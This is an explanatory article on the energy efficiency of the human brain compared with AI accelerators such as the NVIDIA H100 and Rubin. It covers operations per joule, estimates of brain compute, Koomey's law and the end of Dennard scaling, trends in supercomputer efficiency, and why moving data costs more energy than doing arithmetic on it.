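# Energy efficiency of the brain and of digital computers: operations per joule, physical limits and the gap

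## What is compared: operations, joules and the two machines

The energy efficiency of a computing machine is the amount of computation it performs per unit of energy. For digital chips, the usual measure is arithmetic operations per joule. Researchers have applied the same measure to the human brain, which runs on about 20 watts, and compared it with chips. Some want to know how far hardware could improve, while others want to know how much hardware an AI system with human abilities would need.

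Published comparisons of the brain's energy efficiency with that of computers differ widely. *Brain-Inspired Computing Can Help Us Create Faster, More Energy-Efficient Devices*, a blog post by Advait Madhavan for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reports that the brain matches a leading supercomputer on a millionth of the power. *More than MACs* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025) finds that some AI chips already match the lower of two estimates for the brain. The division is correct in both, but they start from different counts of what a brain does and compare it with different machines doing different arithmetic.

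### Operations per joule

A joule is a unit of energy, about what it takes to lift an apple by a metre. A watt is a rate of energy use, one joule per second. A chip that draws 700 W therefore uses 700 joules each second, and a 20 W brain uses 20.

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers that a computer holds in a form of scientific notation, with some digits for the value and some for the exponent. FLOP/s is the number of these done each second. Divide it by watts and the seconds cancel:

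(FLOP/s) ÷ (J/s) = FLOP/J

Hardware rankings often use FLOP/s per watt, which is the same as FLOP per joule because a watt is one joule per second. A machine that works at a tenth of the rate on a tenth of the power has the same rating, so the slow brain and a fast chip can at least be compared on the same scale.

Most of the arithmetic in a neural network consists of multiply-accumulates (MACs), each of which multiplies an input by a stored weight and adds the product to a running total. NVIDIA, which makes the chip in the worked example below, counts each MAC as two FLOP. Multiplying an M-by-K table of numbers by a K-by-N table therefore takes M × N × K MACs, or 2 × M × N × K FLOP. Counting each MAC as one operation instead would halve the chip's calculated efficiency.

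Precision is the number of bits a machine uses to store each number. FP64 uses 64 bits, FP16 uses 16, FP8 uses 8 and FP4 uses 4. Eight bits allow at most 256 distinct values. One of the H100's two FP8 formats uses one bit for the sign, four for the exponent and three for the digits. This is too imprecise for many scientific simulations but often good enough for a neural network, where each sum combines many rough terms. NVIDIA (2022) reports that FP8 halves storage and doubles throughput compared with FP16. FLOP counts at different precisions are therefore not directly comparable.

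### The chip

An accelerator is a chip built for neural-network arithmetic. The NVIDIA H100, announced in 2022, is a convenient example because its specifications are public and many comparisons with the brain use it, although two newer generations, Blackwell and Rubin, have followed. Its heavy arithmetic is done by 528 tensor cores, circuits specialised for MACs on blocks of numbers, spread over 132 processors. The same piece of silicon holds a small amount of fast memory, with 256 kilobytes in each processor and a shared cache of 50 megabytes. The weights of a large language model do not fit in this memory, so they are stored in 80 gigabytes of external memory, in stacks of memory chips packaged beside the main chip, and read at up to 3.35 × 10^12 bytes per second.

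That stream is often too slow for the tensor cores. At its peak the chip does 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s in FP16, or about 295 FLOP for every byte that arrives. An FP16 weight takes up two bytes, so each weight must be used in roughly 295 MACs each time it is fetched from external memory, or the arithmetic units sit idle. A model answering a single user uses each weight about once per fragment of text it generates. Operators therefore batch requests, processing many together so that one fetch serves all of them.

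A chip therefore has two efficiencies. Peak efficiency is the maximum operations per second listed on the datasheet, divided by the rated power. Delivered efficiency is the number of operations per joule the chip achieves on a real workload, which is lower than the peak, sometimes much lower.

### The cortex

The cortex is the folded outer sheet of the brain. Like the rest of the brain, it signals mainly through neurons. The whole brain has about 86 billion neurons. It also has roughly as many cells of other kinds (Carlsmith, 2020, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*). A neuron has a cell body, branching dendrites that receive signals and a long axon that sends them. Pumps in the neuron's membrane maintain a voltage across it by moving ions in and out. When incoming signals push this voltage past a threshold, channels in the membrane open, ions flow in, and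 a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, travels down the axon.

The axon ends at synapses, narrow junctions with other neurons. A spike that reaches a synapse can trigger the release of a chemical, which opens channels in the next neuron and slightly raises or lowers its voltage. Neuroscientists summarise the expected size of this change as a single number, the synaptic weight. The arrival of one spike at one synapse is a synaptic event. It is the brain's nearest counterpart to a MAC, because a weight acts on an input and the result is added to a running total. Olin-Ammentorp makes this comparison but calls it reductive, since a real synapse releases its chemical over time and partly at random.

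All of this uses energy because pumps must return the ions that have crossed the membrane. The pumps run on ATP, the molecule that supplies energy to cells, and splitting one ATP molecule yields roughly 8 × 10^-20 joules. The brain uses no energy to fetch weights from an external memory, because each synapse both stores its weight and applies it. The brain's interconnect, its axons and dendrites, therefore carries signals but not weights.

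### One comparison, start to finish

NVIDIA's product page lists the H100's FP16 rate as 1,979 × 10^12 FLOP/s. This figure assumes sparsity, a feature that skips some multiplications when enough of a network's weights are zero in a regular pattern. Most networks do not have that pattern. According to a table from the University of Tübingen, rates without sparsity are half as large, so the ordinary, or dense, rate is 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s. The H100's maximum power is 700 W.

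989 × 10^12 FLOP/s ÷ 700 W = 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP/J

Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives the same figure. At that efficiency, one FLOP uses about 0.7 picojoules (0.7 × 10^-12 joules).

For the brain, take 10^15 FLOP/s. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that a computer with this capacity could perform tasks as well as a human brain, given the right software. At 20 W:

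10^15 FLOP/s ÷ 20 W = 5 × 10^13 FLOP/J

The brain comes out about 35 times more efficient. The H100's dense FP16 rate is almost exactly 10^15 FLOP/s, so on these numbers the two machines are about equally fast, and the factor of 35 is the ratio of their power draws, 700 watts to 20.

The chip's operation rate is more certain than the brain's. It follows from the number of circuits on the chip and how fast they run, about 1.9 × 10^12 FLOP/s for each tensor core. When NVIDIA announced the H100, it gave a preliminary dense rate of 1,000 × 10^12 FLOP/s, and the shipping product came within about one per cent of that. The chip's rate does depend on the choice of arithmetic. The table shows how this choice affects the comparison, with the chip's power held at 700 W and the brain's efficiency at 5 × 10^13 FLOP/J.

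| H100 arithmetic | Peak rate (10^12 FLOP/s) | FLOP/J | Brain's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP64, ordinary units | 34 | 4.9 × 10^10 | about 1,000 times |
| FP64, tensor cores | 67 | 9.6 × 10^10 | about 520 times |
| FP16, dense | 989 | 1.4 × 10^12 | about 35 times |
| FP8, dense | 1,979 | 2.8 × 10^12 | about 18 times |
| FP8, with sparsity | 3,958 | 5.7 × 10^12 | about 9 times |

Every row is a correct reading of the manufacturer's specifications, yet the top and bottom rows differ by a factor of more than 100. The power figure also depends partly on which version of the chip is chosen. NVIDIA sells a version called the H100 NVL, with a dense FP16 rate of about 835 × 10^12 FLOP/s at no more than 400 W. On paper that is 2.1 × 10^12 FLOP/J, about 1.5 times the figure for the 700 W version.

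The brain's operation rate can only be estimated, and Carlsmith found anything from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s plausible, a 10,000-fold range. At the top of that range, the brain performs about 3,500 times as many operations per joule as the H100 does at its peak dense FP16 rate. At the bottom, the H100 performs nearly three times as many as the brain. The H100 at its peak is more efficient if the brain's rate is below about 2.8 × 10^13 FLOP/s.

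Other estimates are higher still. *AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends* (2025) assumes 10^18 operations per second at 25 W, or 4 × 10^16 operations per joule. The estimates in Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 study of brain emulation for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute range from 10^15 FLOP/s, for a coarse model of groups of neurons, to 10^43 FLOP/s, for a simulation that tracks individual molecules.

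The estimates are also not all of the same quantity. Carlsmith asked how much computing would be enough to do what the brain does. He distinguished this from the number of FLOP/s "equivalent" to a brain, a notion he thought unclear. He compared it to working out how many bricks would make a bridge that does the same job as a steel one, which doesn't count anything in the steel bridge. Dividing 10^15 FLOP/s by 20 W therefore combines the speed of a hypothetical computer with the power consumption of a real brain.

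The gap in the NIST post is a million-fold, rather than 35-fold as in the worked example, because the post uses a higher figure for the brain and a less efficient machine. Madhavan credits the brain with 10^18 operations per second, a thousand times the figure in the worked example. The machine is Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge that reaches 10^18 FLOP/s on 20 million watts, or 5 × 10^10 FLOP/J. That is about 28 times worse than the H100's FP16 figure, largely because supercomputer rankings are based on FP64 performance. Multiplying 35 by 1,000 and by 28 gives nearly a million. When a reader asked how anyone had measured the brain's exaflop, Madhavan replied that the calculation was back-of-the-envelope and that published estimates fell between 10^15 and 10^18.

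### Which operation, what precision, whose energy

A ratio between brain and chip means something only once its author has answered three questions: which operation, at what precision, and whose energy.

The choice of operation affects the result most. A synaptic event can count as one operation, as two FLOP if it stands in for a MAC, or as many more if the chemistry inside the synapse and the dendrite does work that a single multiplication leaves out. Tables that mix units can mislead. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) lists supercomputers, AI chips, the human brain and the Landauer limit in one column of operations per joule. The Landauer limit is the least heat that erasing a single bit can release. A FLOP involves many such bit operations, and Sharma warns that the rows are not strictly comparable.

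A chip's rating always applies to a particular number format, while estimates for the brain usually don't specify a precision. Olin-Ammentorp uses an estimate that a synapse's strength carries about 4.7 bits of information, or some 26 distinguishable levels. That is closer to FP4 or FP8 than to FP16, and far from FP64. By this measure, the 18-fold lead in the FP8 row is a better comparison than the 35-fold one, and a comparison with a supercomputer's FP64 score greatly overstates the brain's relative efficiency. The match is only suggestive, though, because a neuron may add up its inputs at a different precision from the one at which a synapse stores its strength.

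The energy figure for either machine depends on which parts are counted. Sharma gives 20 W for the "human cortex", while Olin-Ammentorp gives the same figure for the whole brain. A comparison that counts only the cortex's energy must also count only the cortex's operations. The H100 chip's 700 W excludes cooling and power conversion, which in a typical data centre multiply the power used by 1.2 to 1.5, on Sharma's figures. Including them brings one H100 to between 840 and 1,050 W, without the other equipment in its server. The brain likewise depends on a body to feed and cool it, and a whole human body uses about 100 W.

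Changing only these boundaries changes the result of the worked example, which assumes 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain and dense FP16 for the chip. The brain performs about 53 times as many operations per joule as the chip if we count only the brain's own power but include the chip's full share of data-centre overhead. The ratio falls to seven if we count the whole body's power and exclude the chip's overhead.

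## Operations per joule across generations of chips

The H100's 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP/J is one point on a curve that starts with the first electronic computers. The best-known measurement of that curve is by the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey. In *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time*, he recalls that he and three co-authors found in 2011 that computations per unit of energy had doubled every 1.6 years since the beginning of the computer age, a pattern that became known as Koomey's law. At that rate, efficiency grows about 76-fold in a decade. From the mid-1940s to 2000 it would double some 34 times, a factor of more than ten billion.

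Koomey later analyzed the years after 2000 separately, which the 2011 paper had not done, and found that operations per joule doubled every 2.6 years, or rose about 14-fold per decade. Data from the chipmaker AMD for 2008 to 2016 matched this slower trend almost exactly.

### Why the curve bent

Koomey blames the end of Dennard scaling, the rule by which engineers shrank transistors for about three decades. A transistor switches by charging or discharging a small capacitance, C, to the supply voltage, V, and the energy this takes is proportional to C × V². Suppose a new generation makes every length 0.7 times as long. Capacitance falls to 0.7 of its old value. Under Dennard scaling the voltage falls to 0.7 as well, so the energy per switch becomes

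0.7 × 0.7² ≈ 0.34

of what it was, and a joule pays for nearly three times as many switches. The smaller transistors also switch about 1.4 times as fast, and twice as many fit in the same area. Multiply 2 × 1.4 × 0.34 and the heat from each square millimetre stays about the same, so designers got the extra speed without extra cooling.

The voltage could not keep falling because a transistor that is switched off still leaks a little current, and the leak grows steeply as designers lower the voltage at which the transistor turns on. With V fixed, the same shrink cuts the energy per switch only to 0.7 of its previous value, a gain of 1.4 times instead of three. Running all the new transistors at the higher speed would also double the heat per square millimetre. Chipmakers therefore held clock speeds roughly level and added more processors side by side, which suits neural networks well because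 their arithmetic splits easily into parallel pieces.

Koomey's figures are for efficiency at full output. He and Samuel Naffziger of AMD argued in 2016 that this is the wrong measure for a laptop, which idles most of the day, and that efficiency in typical use had been improving faster than peak efficiency. For accelerators in data centres, which owners try to keep busy, peak efficiency is more relevant.

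*Evolution of Computing Energy Efficiency* (Prieto, Prieto and Escobar, 2024, *Cluster Computing*) found a slightly smaller slowdown than Koomey did. It studied supercomputers from 2008 to 2023 and found that the maximum efficiency doubled every 2.29 years, or rose roughly 21-fold per decade. The data cover 9,682 machines from thirty editions of the TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, according to AlphaGalileo's press release on the study, *UGR researchers conclude that the energy efficiency of supercomputers doubles*. Performance doubled faster than efficiency, every 1.85 years, so the machines also drew increasing power.

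These machines improved faster than Koomey's post-2000 line, which is a little surprising because Dennard scaling had not resumed. One likely reason is that supercomputers adopted graphics processing units (GPUs) during those years. GPUs devote more of their transistors to arithmetic than general-purpose processors do. If so, part of the measured gain came from changing the kind of chip.

### Accelerators from 2016 to 2026

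AI accelerators have changed in kind even more, and the table below separates the changes by precision. Each cell gives the peak dense rate in 10^12 FLOP/s, followed by the efficiency in 10^12 FLOP/J in brackets. A dash means the chip lacks the format or its maker publishes no rate for it. The FP32 column is for the chip's ordinary arithmetic units, and the FP16 column is for its matrix units, such as NVIDIA's tensor cores, except for the P100, which has no matrix units.

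| Chip | Year | Power (W) | FP32 | FP16 | FP8 | FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA P100 | 2016 | 300 | 10.6 (0.035) | 21 (0.071) | – | – |
| NVIDIA V100 | 2017 | 300 | 15.7 (0.052) | 125 (0.42) | – | – |
| NVIDIA A100 | 2020 | 400 | 19.5 (0.049) | 312 (0.78) | – | – |
| Google TPU v4 | 2021 | 192 | – | 275 (1.4) | – | – |
| NVIDIA H100 | 2022 | 700 | 67 (0.096) | 989 (1.4) | 1,979 (2.8) | – |
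| AMD MI300X | 2023 | 750 | 163 (0.22) | 1,307 (1.7) | 2,615 (3.5) | – |
| Meta MTIA v2 | 2024 | 90 | 2.8 (0.031) | 177 (2.0) | – | – |
| Google TPU v6e | 2024 | – | – | 918 | – | – |
| NVIDIA Blackwell (GB200) | 2024 | 1,200 | 90 (0.075) | 2,500 (2.1) | 5,000 (4.2) | 10,000 (8.3) |
| AMD MI325X | 2024 | 1,000 | 163 (0.16) | 1,307 (1.3) | 2,615 (2.6) | – |
| NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra | 2025 | 1,400 | 80 (0.057) | 2,500 (1.8) | 5,000 (3.6) | 15,000 (10.7) |
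| NVIDIA Rubin | 2026 | 2,300 | 130 (0.057) | 4,000 (1.7) | 17,500 (7.6) | 35,000 (15.2) |

Most of the FP32 and FP16 rates up to Blackwell Ultra match those listed by Epoch AI, which takes its entries from the makers' datasheets. The FP8 and FP4 rates for the two Blackwell chips, and their power limits, come from Wccftech, a hardware news site. NVIDIA publishes Rubin's rates without a wattage. For the older chips, power is the rating on the maker's datasheet, except for Google's tensor processing unit (TPU) v4. Google gives the highest power it measured in use for that chip, 192 W, which makes it look more efficient beside rivals judged by their rated maximum. Google publishes no power figure for the TPU v6e, so that chip's efficiency can't be calculated from public specifications.

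The wattage for Rubin comes from *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026), an analysis by the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis. The chip's two default power settings allow 2,300 W, for the highest speed, and 1,800 W, for what NVIDIA considers the best performance per watt. The table divides the peak rate by 2,300 W. Dividing by 1,800 W would give 19.4 × 10^12 FLOP/J in FP4, but that is an upper bound because the chip is somewhat slower at the lower setting.

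Sparse figures are the most common source of error in such comparisons. NVIDIA also advertises 50 × 10^15 FLOP/s for Rubin in FP4, which it labels as sparse in a footnote. Chu and colleagues explain that the chip detects and skips zeros in the data passing through it, so the speed-up depends on how many zeros a model produces. They report that many engineers doubt it will work well. The advertised five-fold gain comes from comparing this 50 with Blackwell's dense 10, whereas comparing the dense rates of both chips gives a 3.5-fold gain. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets* seems to contain a similar error, since it lists Blackwell Ultra's FP8 rate as more than double Blackwell's. In Wccftech's table, the two chips have the same dense FP8 rate, and the higher number is the sparse one.

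Efficiency does not always rise from one product to the next. AMD's MI325X has the same peak rates as the MI300X but a power rating a third higher, so its peak efficiency is lower. Its larger, faster memory helps with real workloads but does not raise the peak rates. Meta's MTIA v2, built for the company's own services, reaches 2.0 × 10^12 FLOP/J in FP16 at 90 W, ahead of Rubin at full power. A chip with modest speed can run at the operating point where its transistors use the least energy per operation.

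If the brain achieves 5 × 10^13 FLOP/J, as in the worked example, Rubin cuts the brain's efficiency lead from 35 times to about three in FP4, but only to about 29 times in FP16.

### Where the gain came from

Between the P100 and Rubin, the best dense efficiency rose from 0.071 × 10^12 to 15.2 × 10^12 FLOP/J, or about 215-fold in ten years. This is equivalent to a doubling every 1.3 years, faster than Koomey's original law, although Dennard scaling had long since ended. Lower precision, matrix units and better transistors made this possible.

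Lower precision saves energy because a multiplier multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other, so the number of single-digit products grows with the square of the number of digits. FP16 has 11 binary digits of precision, including one that is implied rather than stored, and needs 121 products. The common FP4 format has two and needs four. The rest of the circuit shrinks less, and in practice halving the number of bits has usually about doubled the rate of operations. Shorter numbers also require fewer bits to be sent over the wires.

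Matrix units such as tensor cores save energy by carrying out a whole block of multiply-accumulates on one instruction and using each input several times after reading it. An ordinary processor must fetch and decode an instruction and look up its inputs for every few operations. The V100, the first NVIDIA chip with tensor cores, does 31 × 10^12 FLOP/s in FP16 on its ordinary units and 125 × 10^12 on its tensor cores, four times as much within the same power limit. On the H100 the ratio is about 7.4.

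Holding these factors fixed one after another shrinks the headline gain quickly.

| What is held fixed | Start | End | Gain | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | P100, FP16 | Rubin, FP4 | 215 times | 1.3 years |
| Precision | P100, FP16 | Rubin, FP16 | 25 times | 2.2 years |
| Precision, and matrix units at both ends | V100, FP16 | Rubin, FP16 | 4.2 times | 4.4 years |

Holding precision at FP16 reduces the decade's gain by a factor of nearly nine, which is about 40 per cent of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Starting the comparison from a chip that already had matrix units removes most of the rest.

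The 4.2-fold remainder includes better transistors, later improvements to the tensor cores and all other design changes. FP16 efficiency on ordinary units improved at a similar pace, rising about 2.7-fold in the six years from the P100 to the H100, or doubling every 4.2 years.

These remainders probably understate what transistors contributed. NVIDIA decides how much silicon to devote to each kind of arithmetic, and it has been favoring the new formats at the expense of the old ones. In the FP32 column, Rubin is only 1.6 times as efficient as the P100, and it is worse than the H100. Yet Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) lists an FP32 efficiency of 0.30 × 10^12 FLOP/J, more than eight times the P100's figure, for the L40, a card NVIDIA released in 2022 that also does graphics. The transistors of 2022 could therefore do FP32 arithmetic with far less energy than the H100's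 datasheet suggests. Dividing by a chip's power rating may also understate its FP32 efficiency, because the rating has to cover the chip's most demanding work. On an H100 that is matrix arithmetic, and a program that used only the ordinary units might draw less power.

The step from Blackwell to Rubin shows the designers' choices at work. Chu and colleagues trace the FP4 gain to three changes. Rubin has 224 processors where Blackwell has 160, its clock runs at 2.38 GHz instead of 1.90, and each processor does 32,768 FP4 multiply-accumulates per clock cycle, twice as many as before. With two FLOP per multiply-accumulate, the rate is

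224 × 32,768 × 2 × 2.38 × 10^9 ≈ 35 × 10^15 FLOP/s,

which is the figure on NVIDIA's page, and 3.5 times Blackwell's. The doubled width applies only to FP4 and FP8. FP16 got the additional processors and the faster clock but no wider units, and its rate rose just 1.6-fold.

From Blackwell to Rubin, power rose 1.9-fold, from 1,200 W to 2,300 W. Rubin therefore does about 1.8 times as many operations per joule as Blackwell in FP4 and FP8, but about 17 per cent fewer in FP16. Even if Rubin kept its full speed at the 1,800 W setting, it would do only 7 per cent more FP16 operations per joule than Blackwell, despite a newer 3-nanometre manufacturing process and 60 per cent more transistors.

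NVIDIA had taken the same approach with Blackwell Ultra a year earlier. According to Wccftech, the chip uses the same manufacturing process as Blackwell and has the same number of transistors, 208 billion. It does 50 per cent more FP4 operations per second on 17 per cent more power. Tom's Hardware reports that NVIDIA achieved this by reducing performance in other formats, with the rate for 8-bit integers falling from 4.5 × 10^15 to 0.3 × 10^15 operations per second and the FP64 rate also falling. The FP16 rate stayed level while power rose, so FP16 operations per joule fell by about 14 per cent.

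The FP4 gain is still real, because a model that works as well in FP4 as in FP16 uses less energy to produce its answers. But the number of bits can be halved only twice more, since a number needs at least one bit. The factor of nearly nine is also partly due to NVIDIA's decision to let FP16 performance lag. Blackwell's FP4 rate is four times its FP16 rate, which is what two halvings would normally give.

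### Reconciling two estimates from Epoch AI

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, has published two seemingly inconsistent rates of improvement in the energy efficiency of accelerators. In its 2023 study, the efficiency of GPUs used for machine learning doubled every 3.0 years (range 2.7 to 3.3), or 26 per cent a year. In October 2024 it estimated that the efficiency of leading hardware was improving by 40 per cent a year, doubling about every two years. Over a decade, the slower rate gives a 10-fold gain and the faster one a 29-fold gain.

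The two studies measured different things. The 3.0-year figure is a trend across 43 accelerators, both good and mediocre, and deliberately counts only FP32 operations on ordinary units, which excludes tensor cores and lower precision. The 40 per cent figure follows the leading chips, and the two it names, Meta's MTIA and the H100, rank among the leaders for FP16 operations on matrix units.

A rough calculation suggests that the difference in number format is enough to explain the disagreement. The accelerators in the 2023 study date from 2010 to 2023. Over 13 years, growth of 26 per cent a year compounds to a factor of 20 and growth of 40 per cent a year to a factor of 79, so the faster trend should end up about four times higher. The study's most efficient FP32 chip, the L40, reaches 0.30 × 10^12 FLOP/J. The H100 reaches 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP/J in FP16, 4.7 times as much.

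The 2023 study also compared the speed of different number formats on the same chip. On average, accelerators ran about 8 times as fast in FP16 on matrix units as in ordinary FP32, and about 13 times as fast with 8-bit integers. The H100 ran about 15 and 30 times as fast, respectively. Epoch AI equated the average speed-ups from lower-precision formats with three to nine years of ordinary progress. It warned that using fewer bits explained only part of the gain, because makers also tune their chips for these formats.

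Forecasters therefore need to state which trend they are extending. The 40 per cent rate assumes that designers will keep finding improvements as good as tensor cores or FP8. Someone who expects only the older kind of progress, at a fixed number format, should use 26 per cent or less. How long either trend can last depends on physical limits discussed in a later section.

### Whole machines

In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) collected data on about 500 AI supercomputers and fitted trends to 57 that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they started up between 2019 and 2025. They divided each machine's peak 16-bit rate by the power requirement of the whole data centre, which includes the managing processors, network, power conversion and cooling as well as the chips. Efficiency improved 1.34-fold a year (90 per cent confidence interval 1.25 to 1.43),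 doubling every 2.4 years. Both of Epoch AI's rates for chips fall within that interval.

Pilz and colleagues conclude that nearly all of the gain came from better chips. Efficiency jumped each time a new generation arrived, while cooling and power conversion, already close to their ideal, contributed less than 5 per cent a year. This conclusion follows partly from their method. Where an owner had not disclosed a machine's power, Pilz and colleagues estimated it from the chips, assuming that the chips' share of the equipment's power never changes. Those estimates would not reflect improvements in the network or the managing processors.

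The largest machine in their data, Colossus, belongs to Elon Musk's company xAI. It had 200,000 NVIDIA chips of the H100's generation in March 2025, a peak of 2 × 10^20 FLOP/s and an estimated power requirement of 300 million watts:

2 × 10^20 FLOP/s ÷ 3 × 10^8 W ≈ 6.7 × 10^11 FLOP/J

This is slightly less than half the H100's own rating. At 700 W each, the chips draw 140 million watts, and the rest of the installation needs even more. Efficiency gains have also done little to restrain electricity use. Each year, the leading machines' performance grew 2.5-fold and their power requirement doubled.

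According to NVIDIA, a 100-million-watt data centre with 40,000 Rubin chips has a dense peak of 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP/s in FP4 and 1.6 × 10^20 in FP16, or 1.4 × 10^13 and 1.6 × 10^12 FLOP/J. These efficiencies are within about 10 per cent of the ratings for the bare chip at 2,300 W, which looks too high. The data centre has 2,500 W per chip, so a chip drawing 2,300 W would leave only 200 W for its share of everything else. The chips presumably run at a lower power setting, in which case they would not quite reach the peak rate that the calculation assumes.

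The Green500 ranks the machines on the TOP500 by energy efficiency, using measurements rather than peak ratings. Each computer solves a large system of linear equations in FP64, a test called High Performance Linpack, and its score is the number of operations it performs per second divided by the power it draws. Hardware runs this test more efficiently than many real workloads. But the precision has stayed the same since the list began, so none of the trend in efficiency comes from using shorter numbers.

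For most of the Green500 list's history, the efficiency of its top machines improved at about the pace that Prieto and colleagues found. EnterpriseTech's *Wu Feng Analyzes Green500 Data to Find a Path to Exascale Computing* (2013) gives the early winners, including an IBM Blue Gene machine with 3.57 × 10^8 FLOP/J in 2007 and the University of Tennessee's Beacon with 2.5 × 10^9 FLOP/J in 2012. In November 2024, TOP500 (2024) ranked the German machine JEDI first, with 7.27 × 10^10 FLOP/J. The top efficiency thus rose by a factor of about 200 from 2007 to 2024, or a doubling every 2.2 years.

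Progress at the top then nearly stopped. The leader in TOP500's *Green500 June 2026* (2026) is KAIROS, at the University of Toulouse, with 7.33 × 10^10 FLOP/J, less than 1 per cent better than JEDI after 19 months. A doubling every 2.29 years would have raised the record to about 1.17 × 10^11 FLOP/J. Larger systems also lose some efficiency. On the same list, ROMEO-2025 has the same architecture as KAIROS and more than three times the performance, but reaches 7.09 × 10^10 FLOP/J.

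The eight most efficient machines on that list all use NVIDIA chips of the H100's generation, which dates from 2022. Few newer systems are being added that could displace them. The November 2026 edition of the TOP500 had 27 new entries, the fewest ever (TOP500, 2026). Newer AI chips might not improve efficiency on the list much either. Rubin's listed FP64 rate is 33 × 10^12 FLOP/s, about the same as the H100's on ordinary units and half what the H100 reaches on its tensor cores, and Rubin uses more than three times the power. Its rated FP64 efficiency is therefore about 1.4 × 10^10 FLOP/J, against as much as 9.6 × 10^10 for the H100. In four years, NVIDIA's best dense figure for neural-network operations per joule rose more than five-fold, from FP8 on the H100 to FP4 on Rubin, while its flagship's rated efficiency at FP64, the arithmetic the Green500 measures, fell several-fold.

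## Where the energy goes inside a digital chip

At peak throughput, an H100 uses about 1.4 picojoules (pJ) for each FP16 multiply-accumulate. The multiplication and addition use only about 0.3 pJ of that, based on the figure of 0.15 pJ per FP16 operation in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023). Most of the rest goes to moving numbers to the circuits that need them. Arithmetic uses an even smaller share of the energy on real workloads.

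### One multiply-accumulate, step by step

To use a weight stored in external memory, an accelerator fetches it, carries it across the chip to one of its processors and puts it in that processor's local memory. The weight then moves into a register, a tiny store beside the arithmetic unit. The unit multiplies the weight by the input, adds the product to a running total and writes the total back to a register.

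Chip designers often quote the energy figures that Mark Horowitz of Stanford University presented in a 2014 keynote. *Dark Memory and Accelerator-Rich System Optimization in the Dark Silicon Era* (2016) lists such figures for 45 nm, a manufacturing process of the late 2000s. The table below compares that paper's figures for a 16-bit number with newer ones, mostly from Ho and colleagues.

| Step | 45 nm (pJ) | Recent chips (pJ) |
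|---|---|---|
| Fetch the weight from external memory | 640 | about 80 |
| Carry it across the chip | – | about 10 |
| Read it from local memory | 8 to 11 | roughly 3 to 9 |
| Read or write a register | 0.12 to 0.23 | – |
| Multiply | 0.62 | about 0.15 |
| Add | 0.18 | about 0.15 |

The two columns don't match perfectly, since the arithmetic is on integers in the first and on FP16 numbers in the second. Ho and colleagues took their figures from several sources, not from one manufacturing process, and offer them as illustrations. They give the energy needed to move one bit (5 pJ from external memory, 0.6 pJ across the chip), and the table shows 16 times those amounts. The newer figure for local memory is an estimate for 7 nm, found by dividing the 45 nm figure by 1.3 to 2.4. McLellan (2021) reports that range of improvement in *Ten Lessons from Three Generations of Google TPUs*, citing a paper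 by Google's engineers.

The same Google paper reports a 6.3-fold improvement in external memory, which would reduce 640 pJ to about 100 pJ, close to the 80 pJ in the table. Most of that gain came from packaging. Manufacturers now stack the memory chips and place them right beside the processor, so the bits travel a shorter distance.

A multiply-accumulate that fetched its own weight would use nearly 100 pJ on the newer figures, about 70 times the 1.4 pJ implied by the H100's datasheet. The chip can reach its peak performance only by using each weight many times. The H100's memory just keeps up with its tensor cores at 295 multiply-accumulates per fetch, which brings each operation's share of the fetch energy to about 0.27 pJ. Together with 0.3 pJ for the arithmetic, this accounts for about 40 per cent of the 1.4 pJ. Movement within the chip, control circuits and leakage presumably use the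 rest. Writing results back takes little energy, because the running total stays in a register through a long series of additions and only the finished sum leaves the processor.

### Why moving a number costs more than using it

Adding two 32-bit numbers takes about 0.02 picojoules (pJ), while fetching them from main memory takes about 1,300 pJ, roughly 64,000 times as much. This much-quoted comparison comes from Bill Dally, NVIDIA's chief scientist, and colleagues, and Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) repeat it in *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs*.

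Fetching a number from main memory takes far more energy than adding it because the chip has to charge all the wire the number crosses. That wire is centimetres long, while signals in an adder travel only micrometres. Moving the two numbers one millimetre takes 1.9 pJ, nearly a hundred times the energy of adding them. Most of the energy for reading on-chip memory also goes into wires. Reading 64 bits from a 256-megabyte block takes about 58 pJ, and all but 0.6 pJ of that goes into carrying the address in and the data out.

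Better transistors have worsened the imbalance between the energy used to move data and the energy used for arithmetic. According to McLellan, the energy needed to send a signal along a given length of wire fell by less than a factor of two between 45 nm and 7 nm, while logic improved much faster. (A later section explains why.) Lower precision also worsens the imbalance, because it reduces the energy of arithmetic by a larger factor than the energy of movement. In the 45 nm table, fetching a number from external memory takes 512 times as much energy as adding it for 64-bit floating point, and 3,556 times as much for 16-bit integers.

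The factor of 64,000 is nonetheless too high for a neural network on an accelerator. It comes from comparing one of a chip's lowest-energy operations with a fetch that takes about 20 pJ per bit, four times Ho and colleagues' figure. By the newer figures in the table, fetching an FP16 weight takes about 270 times the energy of the multiply-accumulate that uses it.

On a general-purpose processor, the overhead of handling instructions raises the energy used by an addition from 0.02 pJ to about 80 pJ. Google's TPU avoids most of this overhead with a systolic array, a grid of 256 by 256 multipliers that each pass data directly to their neighbour. Norman Jouppi, one of the TPU's designers, estimates in *Architectures for the AI Era* (2025) that the array uses each fetched number more than 100 times and cuts the overhead per operation more than tenfold.

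### Batching

A systolic array can reuse a weight only if it has several inputs to multiply by that weight. A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so a chip serving a single user reads the weights once for every token. Serving 256 users together yields 256 tokens from each reading.

Olin-Ammentorp models the energy per token at batch size b as

E(b) = (mb + k)/b = m + k/b

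Here k is the fixed energy of one step, mainly for loading the weights, and m is the energy that each request adds. As more requests share the chip, m stays the same, but each request's share of k falls in inverse proportion to their number.

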